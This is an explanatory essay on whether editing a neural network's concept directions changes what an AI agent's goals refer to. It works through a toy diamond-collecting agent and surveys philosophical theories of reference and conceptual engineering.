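# Does editing an AI's concepts change what its goals refer to?

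## Concepts, goals and edits inside a network

Concept editing means changing how a trained neural network represents a particular concept, such as a place, a sentiment or a kind of object. Researchers can remove the concept from the network's internal activity, add it where it was absent, or change what it covers, without retraining the network from scratch. Such edits began as experiments on how language models work inside. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that these interventions now also count as a way of adapting a model, alongside retraining it and rewording its instructions. People use them to change a model's tone, truthfulness and readiness to refuse requests.

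Editing a network's concepts is philosophically interesting because it may change what the network's goals refer to. Any system that pursues a goal needs some internal way to tell when it has achieved it. For example, an agent instructed to put diamonds in a vault relies on whatever part of it distinguishes diamonds from other stones. If someone edits that part, the instruction may still refer to diamonds, may refer to something else, or may no longer refer to anything. The vault's owner cannot tell which by reading the instruction, because its wording is the same in every case.

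### How a network holds a concept

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using *weights* (numbers adjusted during training), and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called *activations*. Researchers usually think of a list of a thousand numbers as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each word or piece of a word has its own list, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to.

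Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a reason why training should produce something like a concept. A text can mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as that orange bridge, in any of hundreds of languages. The text that follows depends more on the bridge than on the phrasing, so a network trained to predict the next word does better if it has one internal signal for all these descriptions.

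Researchers usually guess that this signal is a direction in activation space, called a *concept direction*. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the more strongly an input involves the bridge, the further its activation lies along that direction. Researchers read the signal by computing the dot product h·v of the activation vector h and the concept direction v, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

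Diamonds are a stock example because Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose them for a thought experiment on the ground that physics settles what counts as one. Suppose the vault agent's network represents each stone with two numbers, hardness and sparkle, and a later stage scores the stone by taking their dot product with v = (0.8, 0.6). A cut diamond at (1, 1) scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and a rough diamond, hard but dull, at (1, 0) scores 0.8. Cut glass at (0, 1) scores 0.6, and chalk at (0, 0) scores 0. The agent counts a stone as a diamond if its score is above 0.9, so it puts the cut diamond in the vault and leaves the rest on the ground, including the rough diamond.

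The axes of a real network are not labeled, so the researcher has to find v. One common method, described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), averages the activations over examples that show the concept and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Researchers also train *probes*, small classifiers that learn to detect a concept from the activations. Both methods require someone to name the concept first, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting directions overlap slightly, and an SAE is an auxiliary network meant to separate those directions. It learns to represent one layer's activations with a much larger set of components, keeping nearly all of them at zero, and to reconstruct the activations from them. These components are called *SAE features*, and ideally each one corresponds to something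 a person can name.

The direction that a researcher finds may not be the one the network uses. In the four-stone example, the averaging recipe gives (1, 0.5) for the two diamonds and (0, 0.5) for glass and chalk. The difference is (1, 0), which is pure hardness, but the agent's verdicts depend on hardness and sparkle together. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate two claims that the literature often conflates. The first is that a concept is readable from the activations, and the second is that the network uses that pattern to produce its output. A probe can support the first claim, but only an intervention can support the second. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that even a clean separation between classes does not guarantee a consistent direction suitable for editing. Some concepts do not lie along a line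 at all. Lee and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The edits that follow all assume that there is a direction and that v is that direction.

### Erasure, insertion and revision

*Erasure* removes the information about a concept from a representation. The simplest version is a projection:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Here v must have length 1, as (0.8, 0.6) does, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives the formula by looking for the vector h' that has zero dot product with v and is as close to h as possible, so that the edit disturbs the network as little as possible. Moving h at right angles to v doesn't change its dot product with v, so the smallest edit moves h only along v. This gives h' = h − cv for some number c. Setting h'·v to zero gives c = (h·v)/(v·v), which equals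 h·v when v has length 1.

For the cut diamond, the result is (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16), and its new score is −0.096 + 0.096 = 0. Every other stone's score also becomes 0, so no stone passes the threshold and the agent has nothing left to pursue.

The stones still differ, though. Along (−0.6, 0.8), the direction at right angles to v, the cut diamond still scores 0.2, glass 0.8, chalk 0 and the rough diamond −0.6. No single cut-off on that scale isolates the cut diamond, but a rule that accepts anything between 0.1 and 0.5 would. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) therefore describes such methods as reducing "linear accessibility", and warns against treating this as the absence of the information. The paper also shows that a newly fitted reader can undo an edit that only shrinks a direction. Halving each stone's component along v gives scores of 0.7 for the cut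 diamond, 0.3 for glass, 0 for chalk and 0.4 for the rough diamond. The agent again collects nothing, as after full erasure, but a reader with its cut-off at 0.45 would recover all the original verdicts.

*Insertion* adds a concept to a representation:

h' = h + av

The number a sets the strength of the insertion. Because v has length 1, adding av raises every score by exactly a. With a = 0.5, glass rises to 1.1 and now counts as a diamond, as does the rough diamond. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this formula activation addition. It is the basic form of *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Insertion can also replace one concept with another, by projecting out one direction and then adding a different one.

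For this agent, adding 0.5v to every stone has exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4. The agent's verdicts are therefore equally consistent with saying that the stones now look more like diamonds to it than they are and with saying that it has adopted a laxer standard for what a diamond is.

*Revision* keeps the concept in use but changes its definition, its boundary or the facts tied to it. To change the definition, a researcher makes the later stage compute h·u instead of h·v, where u is a new direction, and leaves the activations as they were. The direction a later stage reads is part of its weights, so a revision normally means rewriting weights, and the change persists. An addition to the activations, as Ostermann and colleagues stress, stops as soon as the researcher switches it off. To change the boundary, the researcher moves the 0.9 threshold. Changing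 a fact tied to the concept, such as which hillside has diamonds in it, changes where the agent goes but not how it classifies stones.

Here are the scores under each edit, with bold for the stones that go into the vault:

| Stone | Before | Erase v | Add 0.5v | Revise v to (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut diamond (1, 1) | **1.4** | 0 | **1.9** | **1** |
| Cut glass (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | **1.1** | 0 |
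| Chalk (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rough diamond (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | **1.3** | **1** |

The revision makes the agent accept the rough diamond and leaves its verdicts on cut diamond, glass and chalk unchanged, so a test using only cut stones and chalk would show no difference. Other edits, such as lowering the bar to 0.7 or adding 0.2v, would have produced the same four verdicts, but their results differ from the revision's on stones outside the table. A hard, brilliant imitation at (0.8, 1) scores 1.24 along the old direction, so both the original agent and the agent with the lowered bar take it. It scores 0.8 along (1, 0), so the revised agent leaves it.

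### What a concept is about

Engineers use the word *representation* for any pattern of activity or weights that carries information the network uses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that philosophers require more, because a pattern can correlate with many things at once and the correlation does not establish which of them the pattern stands for. For example, the agent's score rises for diamonds, but also for hard things, sparkling things, and whatever makes the camera register hardness and sparkle.

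*Reference* is the relation between a representation and the things in the world it is about. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "diamond" is every diamond. The *intension* is the rule that gives the extension in every possible situation, including ones that never occur. Concepts with the same extension can differ in intension. If every very hard stone in an agent's district is a diamond, "diamond" and "very hard stone" apply to the same stones there, but they would not if a dealer brought in an equally hard stone made of ceramic. A list of verdicts about what a concept applies to, however long, therefore doesn't determine its intension.

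A *conception* is the set of beliefs and associations that a thinker attaches to a concept, and it may be wrong about the things the concept refers to. Sawyer (2021), in *Concept pluralism in conceptual engineering*, describes a child who sees a whale and exclaims at the gigantic fish. The child's conception of a fish explains the remark but does not make whales fish. In Sawyer's account, concepts secure reference to the world, while conceptions explain why people act as they do. Turner, in *Experimental Philosophy, Conceptual Analysis, and Metasemantics*, gives an example closer to the vault. People plausibly thought of solid things as having no empty space. Physicists then found that tables and rocks are mostly empty space. The sensible conclusion was that the old conception of solidity had been mistaken, and hardly anyone concluded that tables are not solid.

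### Did the revision change the goal?

Whether the move from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) changed the agent's goal depends on which of these things the old direction was.

If the rule "score above 0.9 along v" was the agent's concept and determined which things it covered, then the rough diamond was never part of the agent's goal. The agent made no mistake by leaving the stone on the ground, and the edit gave it a new goal. Suppose instead that the agent's representation referred to diamonds in the chemist's sense, which the essay *ontology identification* spells out as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Then the rule was only a conception of diamonds, as fallible as the idea that solid things have no gaps. The agent was pursuing diamonds both before and after the edit, and the edit made it better at getting them.

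It sounds more natural to say that the edit corrected a mistake, but the example favours that description because whoever tells the story already knows which stones are diamonds. Neither the two numbers nor the threshold specifies carbon, and the revised agent would take the dealer's ceramic, at (1, 0), just as it takes the rough diamond. One could equally say that the agent used to collect jewels and now collects hard things.

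The owner wanted diamonds and so would welcome the edit, but whether that desire also affects what the agent's own representation refers to depends on the theory of reference. According to *externalism*, reference depends partly on facts outside the thinker, such as causal history or experts' usage, so the agent's goal could have been about diamonds all along. A view on which the agent's internal rule alone determines reference rules this out.

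### Four outcomes

An edit to a concept that a goal depends on can end in four ways. The agent may *keep* its goal, which means that the goal is still about the same thing and the agent can still pursue it. The agent may still act differently: if the revision corrected a mistake, it kept its goal and brought home an extra stone. A *retargeted* goal steers the agent competently towards something else. If the agent with 0.5v added now plans trips to the glassworks and picks out the best pieces because it is after glass, the edit has retargeted its goal.

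An *emptied* goal no longer picks out anything the agent can pursue. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) mentions a similar case in language, the name "Pegasus", which on one traditional view has a meaning although it refers to nothing. An agent whose diamond concept has been erased is worse off than someone hunting Pegasus, who has a description to search by and fails because there are no winged horses. The agent lacks even a description, so it could not recognize a diamond in front of it.

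With *lost competence*, the goal is still about diamonds, but the agent has become worse at recognising, finding or carrying them. A scratched lens would cause this, and a clumsy edit might too. From outside, this can look the same as an emptied goal, since the vault stays empty in both cases. An observer could tell the two apart if the agent had a second way of identifying diamonds, such as reading a dealer's certificate. If it still fetches certified stones after the erasure, it has lost the ability to recognise diamonds by sight but kept the goal of collecting them. The simple agent has only one score and one threshold, so this test can't be used on it.

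Whether the referent changed, whether the behaviour changed and whether the agent became less competent are therefore separate questions. Given a tray of cut diamonds, glass and chalk, the revised agent behaves exactly as before, even if its goal is new. Scratching an agent's lens, by contrast, changes its behaviour without changing its goal.

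## What fixes the reference of an internal state

The move from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) led the diamond agent to collect rough diamonds. Philosophers disagree about what fixes reference, and so about whether this move corrected a mistake or gave the agent a new goal. They developed their theories for names, public words and animal brains, so each theory needs some adjustment before it applies to a network.

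### Causal history

In Saul Kripke's theory of names, a baptism fixes what a name refers to. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on. Somebody at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman without knowing anything that singles him out, because the name's reference depends on where the chain began. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, explains that Kripke also requires each person who picks up the name to intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Kripke held that words for natural kinds work the same way. Once people have attached "water" to the stuff in their rivers, the word applies to whatever has the same chemical structure, and a whole community can be wrong about what that includes.

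A network does not take part in baptisms, and it probably has no intentions about words. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, therefore propose that training fixes the reference of its outputs instead. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. Programmers label old cases as high or low risk, score the network's outputs against the labels, and adjust its weights to improve the score. On this proposal, an output comes to mean "high risk" because training anchored it to that property.

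Suppose a gemmologist labelled the diamond agent's training stones, and all the diamonds among them happened to be cut. If anchoring depends on the property the labeller had in mind, the agent's representation referred to diamonds all along, and the edit corrected an error. If it depends on whatever property the stones labelled as diamonds shared, there is no clear answer, because they were all diamonds, all cut diamonds, and all hard, sparkling things.

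An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so pointing at one doesn't settle which kind a new word names. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. Koch adopts Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's answer, which is that the descriptions people associate with the word when they attach it to a sample pick out the relevant kind. If a causal theory includes this answer, the thinker's conception partly fixes reference.

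The scoring rule makes the referent even harder to identify. If an applicant is high risk and the network gives that a probability of p, the version of the Brier score that Cappelen and Dever use is 2(1 − p)², and the log-loss is −log p. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty by less than 2 per cent, from 1.960 to 1.996, but raises the log-loss (in base 10) by 50 per cent, from 2 to 3. Two networks trained on the same labels with different scoring rules will therefore learn to avoid different errors. Cappelen and Dever imagine that bitcoin speculators are especially hard to assess. The simplest property that fits one network's training might then be "high risk", and the simplest that fits the other's might be "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a speculator". So even a complete record of the training may not single out one referent.

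Language models learn mostly from text, so the people who wrote that text take the labeller's place. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports a 2025 argument by Steffen Koch that a model's names, and some of its general terms, inherit their reference from the training text, because its writers were already using those words to refer. If "diamond" is one of these terms, a language model that chose stones from written descriptions would refer to diamonds both before and after the edit, and the edit would again be a correction. Rhee accepts the inheritance but points out that a chain of use doesn't explain how a model's internal organisation uses the inherited reference. This matters because an edit changes internal states, and showing that the word "diamond" refers to diamonds doesn't yet show that the direction v does.

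### Function

A causal theory also has to explain error. Jerry Fodor asked what makes a mental state represent dogs if a horse in poor light also triggers it. Both dogs and horses cause the state, so the theory needs a reason not to say that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is never wrong. *Teleosemantic* theories, which Landau and Keren trace to Ruth Millikan, answer that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. Its function comes from the history that explains why the state exists. If the state survived because it helped animals deal with dogs, then it represents dogs, and it misrepresents a horse that triggers it.

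Nicholas Shea extended this idea from evolution to learning. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains Shea's account with a frog that snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed, even if its catch was small, black and flying. Feedback in training can fix standards of success in the same way.

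Whether the edit repaired or damaged the diamond agent then depends on what earned the reward, so the answer could differ for two agents with identical weights. If the agent earned reward for stones that tested positive for carbon in a laboratory, it was failing whenever it left a rough diamond behind, and the edit repaired it. If a jeweller rewarded it for stones that looked good in a window, its function was to find jewels, and the edit damaged it.

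Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, so it rewards only the prediction. Language models usually go through further training, and training on human ratings can reward answers for being true. An internal state could therefore start with a function that concerns text and later acquire one that concerns Poland.

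### Structure and role

Other theories start with how a system is organised now. On a *structural correspondence* theory, a representation works like a map, in that relations among the internal states mirror relations among things outside. Williams describes experiments in which language models' activations for colour words partly mirrored the similarities between the colours themselves. But such mirroring can easily arise by coincidence. For example, distances between points in a frog's neural activity might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore also requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the match explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

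There is some evidence of such sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, whose work Williams discusses, extracted a vector from a model that was turning "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" led it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is at most part of the explanation.

The edit to the diamond agent changes which differences the later stage responds to. It doesn't change the activations, so hardness and sparkle correspond to the stones exactly as before. For the four stones, the new scores perfectly match both the division between diamonds and other stones and the division between hard and soft stones. Choosing between these matches requires asking which one explains the agent's success, and Williams answers that kind of question by looking at the training.

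A *conceptual role* theory does not need the history. It says that a concept's content is the role it plays in thinking: what triggers it, what follows from it and what it leads the thinker to do. Cappelen and Dever note that "and" has always been the best case for this view, since it is easier to say how people reason with the word than to find something it refers to. The diamond agent's concept has a simple role. Certain mixtures of hardness and sparkle trigger it, and it triggers collecting. On this theory, the edit changes the concept because it changes the triggers, so the agent has a new goal.

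This verdict raises a problem, because if every link in the agent's thinking counts towards the role, then telling it about diamonds on another hillside also changes its concept. The theorist has to say which links matter, and it isn't obvious how to do so without assuming an answer to the question about the edit. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises a different difficulty. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have thought about their liquids in the same way, but most philosophers judge that they were thinking about different things. If that's right, a role inside the thinker's head does not determine reference.

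### Reference that depends on the interpreter

Cappelen and Dever don't think a network's history will always determine what the network refers to. When that history leaves several candidates, they prefer the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. They adapt this from Timothy Williamson, who would maximise the speaker's knowledge.

If every very hard stone in a district is a diamond, an owner who takes the edited agent's "yes" to mean "diamond" will learn something true about each stone the agent brings home, including the rough ones. On this principle, then, the edit looks like a correction. Once the dealer's ceramic arrives, the owner would learn more by taking "yes" to mean "hard", and the reference of the agent's state might shift even though nobody has changed the network. Cappelen and Dever accept consequences of this kind. In one of their examples, an economic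 forecaster trained on data about the whole United States comes to rely mainly on data from California, and which economy its forecasts are about depends partly on what its users want to know.

That seems more plausible for a credit score than for a goal. A credit score is a tool for informing a bank, so it is somewhat reasonable to let the bank's interests settle what it means. But an owner who asks whether an edit changed what the agent is pursuing wants to learn about the agent, so "it depends on your interests" is a strange reply. Eklund raises a more technical objection in *AI and Alien Languages*. Cappelen and Dever use their principle to choose between theories of reference, but we can then ask what makes that principle correct, and ask the same about any answer. Eklund suggests treating the principle as one general theory of meaning that competes with the others.

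An internal state may also refer to something that has no name. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather and traffic data to find out why lifespans in a community are falling. It finds a factor that no human concept covers, which connects some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. Eklund compares such cases to Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. He finds it obvious that a language could have predicates like that. He treats languages without subjects and predicates, or without sentences that are true or false, as a separate and harder question.

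A concept edit could easily produce a grue-like concept. If the researcher had turned the agent's direction to roughly (0.95, 0.31), the agent would collect stones whose hardness and sparkle, added with particular weights, exceed 0.9, and English has no word for those stones. Mismatches between human and machine concepts also affect instructions. Cappelen and Dever observe that nobody can give a machine the rule that it must not injure humans, in those terms, if it has no concept of injury.

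### Do language models refer at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. On their view, there is therefore no reference to explain in language models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the role of intentions with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, and her intention makes it false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then generalise, arguing that any string of letters could have meant anything and that the conventions that give it a meaning differ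 from place to place. A "boot" is footwear in Toronto and may be part of a car in London, so an intention is needed to settle which conventions a speaker is following. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's concept of the flying mammal explains why she said "bat".

They think language models lack even this. A model receives numbers that stand for fragments of text, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language, since the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. Its training rewards it for predicting the next fragment. They also say that the letters b-a-t get the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

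The vector that enters the network for "bat" is the same whether the word means the animal or the baseball bat. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. A model can therefore have an internal state that distinguishes the two senses and helps to explain its next word. It is debatable whether such a state amounts to an implicit intention, but the way the model encodes its input doesn't rule that out.

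Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye set out to answer, instead reject the demand for intentions. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was actually Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although her only belief about him is wrong. Apparently, she only needed to get the name from people who use it for him in order to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model can refer in the same way, since its training data are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

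Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example of Kripke's. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark also got the name from the community, but isn't referring to the emperor, because they don't intend to keep using it for him. But the aardvark's owner intends to start a new use, so the example doesn't show whether a speaker with no intention either way would still refer to the emperor. A model trained to continue text as people would is closer to Lucy than to the aardvark's owner. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some minimal intention to go along with a community's usage may be necessary, but they see no clear argument that models can't have one.

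Another sceptical argument is based on models' lack of contact with the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It can send plausible replies about coconuts but can't connect the signals to coconuts. Williams thinks this doesn't settle the matter, because a model's success at a text-only task, such as answering factual questions, might still depend on how well its internal structure matches the world.

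If the sceptics are right, a language model's words refer to nothing before or after an edit, so the edit can't change what they refer to. It can still change what the model does and how well it does it. This dispute doesn't apply to the diamond agent, because it has a camera and produces no words.

### The argument that an edit cannot change reference

Koch's paper concerns *conceptual engineering*, the project of improving concepts deliberately. If causal history fixes what a word refers to, then philosophers who persuade each other to think differently about the subject will not have changed the word's meaning. A parallel argument applies to networks:

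1. History, function or community usage fixes what an internal state refers to.
2. An edit alters only the present internal state.
3. So at the moment of the edit the state keeps its referent, and only the agent's conception of that referent changes.

On this argument, changing the agent's direction changes its idea of what diamonds are like, whether the edit is good or bad. With the direction (0, 1), the agent would collect cut glass and ignore rough diamonds. Its goal would still be about diamonds, but it would have a very poor idea of how to recognise one.

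Conceptual role theorists reject the first premise. Externalists don't have to accept it either, since they hold only that outside facts help fix reference. Twin Earth shows that reference can differ while everything inside the head stays the same, which leaves open whether a change inside the head can also change reference.

On Devitt and Sterelny's mixed theory, for instance, the descriptions associated with a word help determine which kind a sample stands for. But this applies only to the descriptions people had when they attached the word to the sample. Editing the agent's conception today would not alter the attachments made during training, though it would affect later ones. So the conclusion about the moment of editing could still hold even if the first premise is too strong.

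The second premise leaves out that an edit is also an event in the agent's history. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that recognises Pacific black ducks. Without retraining it, programmers run a program that adjusts its weights to fit a description of the typical colouring of eider ducks. The edited network reliably labels photographs of eiders. They say that whether its reports are about eiders depends on whether this way of passing on a concept preserves reference, and they leave that open. If the programmers' purpose counts as a kind of baptism, the reports are about eiders from the start.

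Purposes would then make a difference that no inspection of the network could reveal, because a hardware fault could change the weights in exactly the same way. In Donald Davidson's Swampman case, an extreme version of this one, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy walks and talks like the original, but on a theory that ties content to past selection, its thoughts are not about anything. Eklund regards this result as arguably unwelcome, and as a reason to doubt that such a theory covers every possible thinker. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that Swampman would at first have no settled content, but holds that he would acquire it as he learned from success and failure. Unlike Swampman, the duck recogniser changed by the fault has a training history, but that history concerns black ducks, so a historical theory might count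 every eider it reports as an error.

A goal's referent might also change even if no internal state's referent does. The revision to (1, 0) makes the diamond agent's later stage read only the hardness signal, and training may well have given that signal the function of registering hardness. If so, one can conclude that the goal's referent has changed, because the goal now depends on a state that was about hardness all along. People can't usually rewire themselves like this, which may be why philosophers writing about changing concepts have said little about it. For edits that change which direction a later stage reads, this seems to me a more serious problem than either premise.

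### How reference drifts afterwards

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the moment of the edit. Gareth Evans pointed out that a name's reference can change without anyone deciding to change it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied the name to the island, although he meant to use it as his informants did. By Kripke's rule, it should still refer to the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. As travellers' reports and maps of the island accumulated, the island became that source.

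Koch describes one person going through such a change. In 1750 Mary travels from Earth to Twin Earth, sees a lake and says there is water even here. She is wrong, because the lake is full of XYZ. She settles there, drinks and swims in XYZ for decades, and as an old woman says again that there is a lot of water. Koch judges that her word now refers to the local liquid, so she is right. Philosophers call this pattern *slow switching*, from Tyler Burge's discussions of people moved between such environments. Mary can't detect the switch by examining her own thoughts, because the two liquids look and taste the same to her.

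On Devitt's account, a word in the period in between can refer to one thing to degree k and to another to degree 1 − k, depending on how much of the speaker's thinking each has caused. Suppose the diamond agent updates itself on the stones it collects, and 900 diamonds shaped its representation before the edit. After the edit, it also collects the dealer's ceramic. If every piece counted equally, 300 pieces of ceramic would leave its representation referring to diamonds to degree 900/1,200, or 0.75, and after 900 pieces neither material would dominate. Evans denied that dominance is just a matter of counting, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change. An agent with fixed weights and no memory accumulates nothing, so its reference could drift only through changes in how people use the agent.

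Retraining can change reference faster. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a network to predict which loans will default, then changes the feedback to penalize errors more when they lose more money. The network's answers now match actual defaults less often, which fits two readings. If its "no" still means "this loan will default", the network has become less competent. If the new feedback has changed the meaning to "this loan will default expensively", it may not be making more mistakes.

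Cappelen and Dever's cancer detector, which keeps adjusting its categories after training, is harder to judge. Its classifications might come to differ from its original labels because it is correcting the doctors' mistakes, because it now tracks a medically sounder category than cancer, or because it has drifted towards a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many questions about whether reference survived such changes have no answer yet, and will get one only as people settle on ways of talking about these systems.

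Koch thinks the gradual theories are encouraging for conceptual engineers. No individual can change what "water" refers to just by deciding to, but a community can by applying the word differently for long enough. Koch calls this "collective long-range control". Engineers of neural networks have more control, because a single team can change a direction in an afternoon and then control the data, the feedback and the instructions to users that would give the edited state a new referent.

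Mark Pinder and Jared Riggs have argued that externalism matters less to conceptual engineering than it seems. Pinder thinks so because conceptual engineers can aim to change what speakers mean when they use a word, whatever the word means in the public language. Koch similarly concedes that people who want to reform a concept may often get what they need by changing beliefs about its referent.

Much the same is true of the diamond agent's owner, who cares about what ends up in the vault. On a historical theory, the agent with the direction (0, 1) still has the goal of collecting diamonds, and every piece of glass it brings home is an error. But nothing in the agent registers an error, and it can seek out glass and walk past rough diamonds as competently as an agent with a retargeted goal would. On this theory, a developer could truthfully tell the owner that the edit had not changed what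 the goal refers to, even while the vault filled with glass.

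## When a revised concept is still about the same thing

If facts outside a thinker fix what a concept refers to, someone who edits the concept may change less than they meant to. Conceptual engineers are more often accused of changing too much. Some have proposed that a person's beliefs include information stored on a device they keep at hand, or that "misogyny" should name a set of social forces rather than a kind of hatred. Critics reply that the new concept is about something else, so it can't improve anyone's thinking about the old subject. The diamond agent's owner might likewise object that the edited agent hasn't got better at collecting diamonds, because it now collects something else under the old name.

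### Strawson's objection

The complaint goes back to a dispute about *explication*, a method that Rudolf Carnap recommended to philosophers in 1950. Carnap defined it as transforming an inexact concept into an exact one or, rather, replacing the first by the second (quoted in Koch 2021, *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*). For example, a physicist can replace the everyday notions of warm and cold with temperature. Carnap's "or, rather" already raises the question of whether the old concept survives.

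P. F. Strawson answered in 1963 that exact scientific concepts don't help someone who is puzzled by an everyday one. Offering them, he wrote, is "to change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

Koch points out that Strawson's critique was an argument about what philosophy is for. Strawson compared philosophers to grammarians, who describe rules that speakers already follow, and on that view any revision is irrelevant. Pinder (2017), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, also thinks that "changes the subject" is an unfair summary of the critique. People who raise the modern worry accept some revisions and ask which ones go too far. That question is the one that matters for edits to a network, since an engineer who changes the diamond agent's direction isn't trying to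 describe the direction it already had.

Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, sets the worry out as an argument:

1. Engineering a concept only ever amounts to replacing it.
2. Anyone who replaces a concept changes the topic.
3. To engineer a concept, one has to keep to its topic.
4. So nobody can engineer a concept.

*Replacement* here means putting a different concept in the old one's place. The alternative is to change a concept while it remains the same concept, as a house remains the same house after it is repainted. An engineer's revision of v to (1, 0) could be either. A second version of the argument swaps the third premise for the claim that changing the topic is bad, and concludes that conceptual engineering is bad.

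### Changing the topic on purpose

The quickest reply is to reject the third premise. Knoll's *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) accepts that conceptual engineering changes the topic, and proposes that its main goal should be to change topics for the better. Knoll also warns that theories of topic continuity can do harm, because people who believe they share a topic are more likely to overlook that they are only disagreeing about words.

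Koch goes further and argues that topics play no useful part in deciding which revisions to accept. In Koch's thought experiment, two philosophers persuade nearly everyone to count information on external devices as belief. A third then convinces everyone, with a proof, that this revision replaced the old concept of belief and changed the topic. Koch thinks the original reasons for the proposal would be just as good as before.

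This is convincing for philosophers choosing what to study, but less so for a goal that one party has given to another. A researcher who moves to a better question loses only the old question, but an owner who wanted diamonds has a reason to want the topic preserved, since they could otherwise receive something the engineer considers better instead of diamonds. Koch's point still applies to deciding whether to make the edit, because the owner should look at what the agent will do, not at how a theory of concepts classifies the change.

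Jennifer Nado concedes less than Knoll. According to Kocurek, Nado agrees that changing a concept changes the subject, but holds that a revision can still succeed if the new concept serves the old one's function. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, also concedes that the subject changes, but looks for continuity in the inquiry instead. Kocurek lists Belleri among those who reject the second premise, but this concession fits better with rejecting the third premise.

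Belleri distinguishes two kinds of inquiry. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants to know about the animals that people currently call fish, so redefining "fish" would not answer the question. Belleri calls such inquiries *semantically conservative*. In a *semantically progressive* inquiry, the people asking are prepared to redefine the words in their question. Belleri imagines a philosopher, Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. At first Erika takes free will to be the capacity to do otherwise. Midway through, she redefines it as being the sole source of one's actions, and then answers yes. The subject has changed, but Erika's aim throughout was to answer her original question, and she was open to redefining its terms.

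An owner could give the diamond agent a conservative instruction, such as "Collect what we now count as diamonds," or a progressive one, such as "Collect diamonds, and improve your idea of them as you go." If the original rule expressed what the owner counted as diamonds, the revision to (1, 0) violates the conservative instruction. The same revision may be what the progressive instruction requires.

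Even a progressive inquiry has limits. Someone who revises "fish" while asking whether whales are fish may lose track of the original question. Someone asking whether phlogiston is toxic has to drop the question after learning that phlogiston doesn't exist. Belleri offers no general rule for how much change is too much. The inquirers may set the limit at the start or as they go along.

### Many small edits

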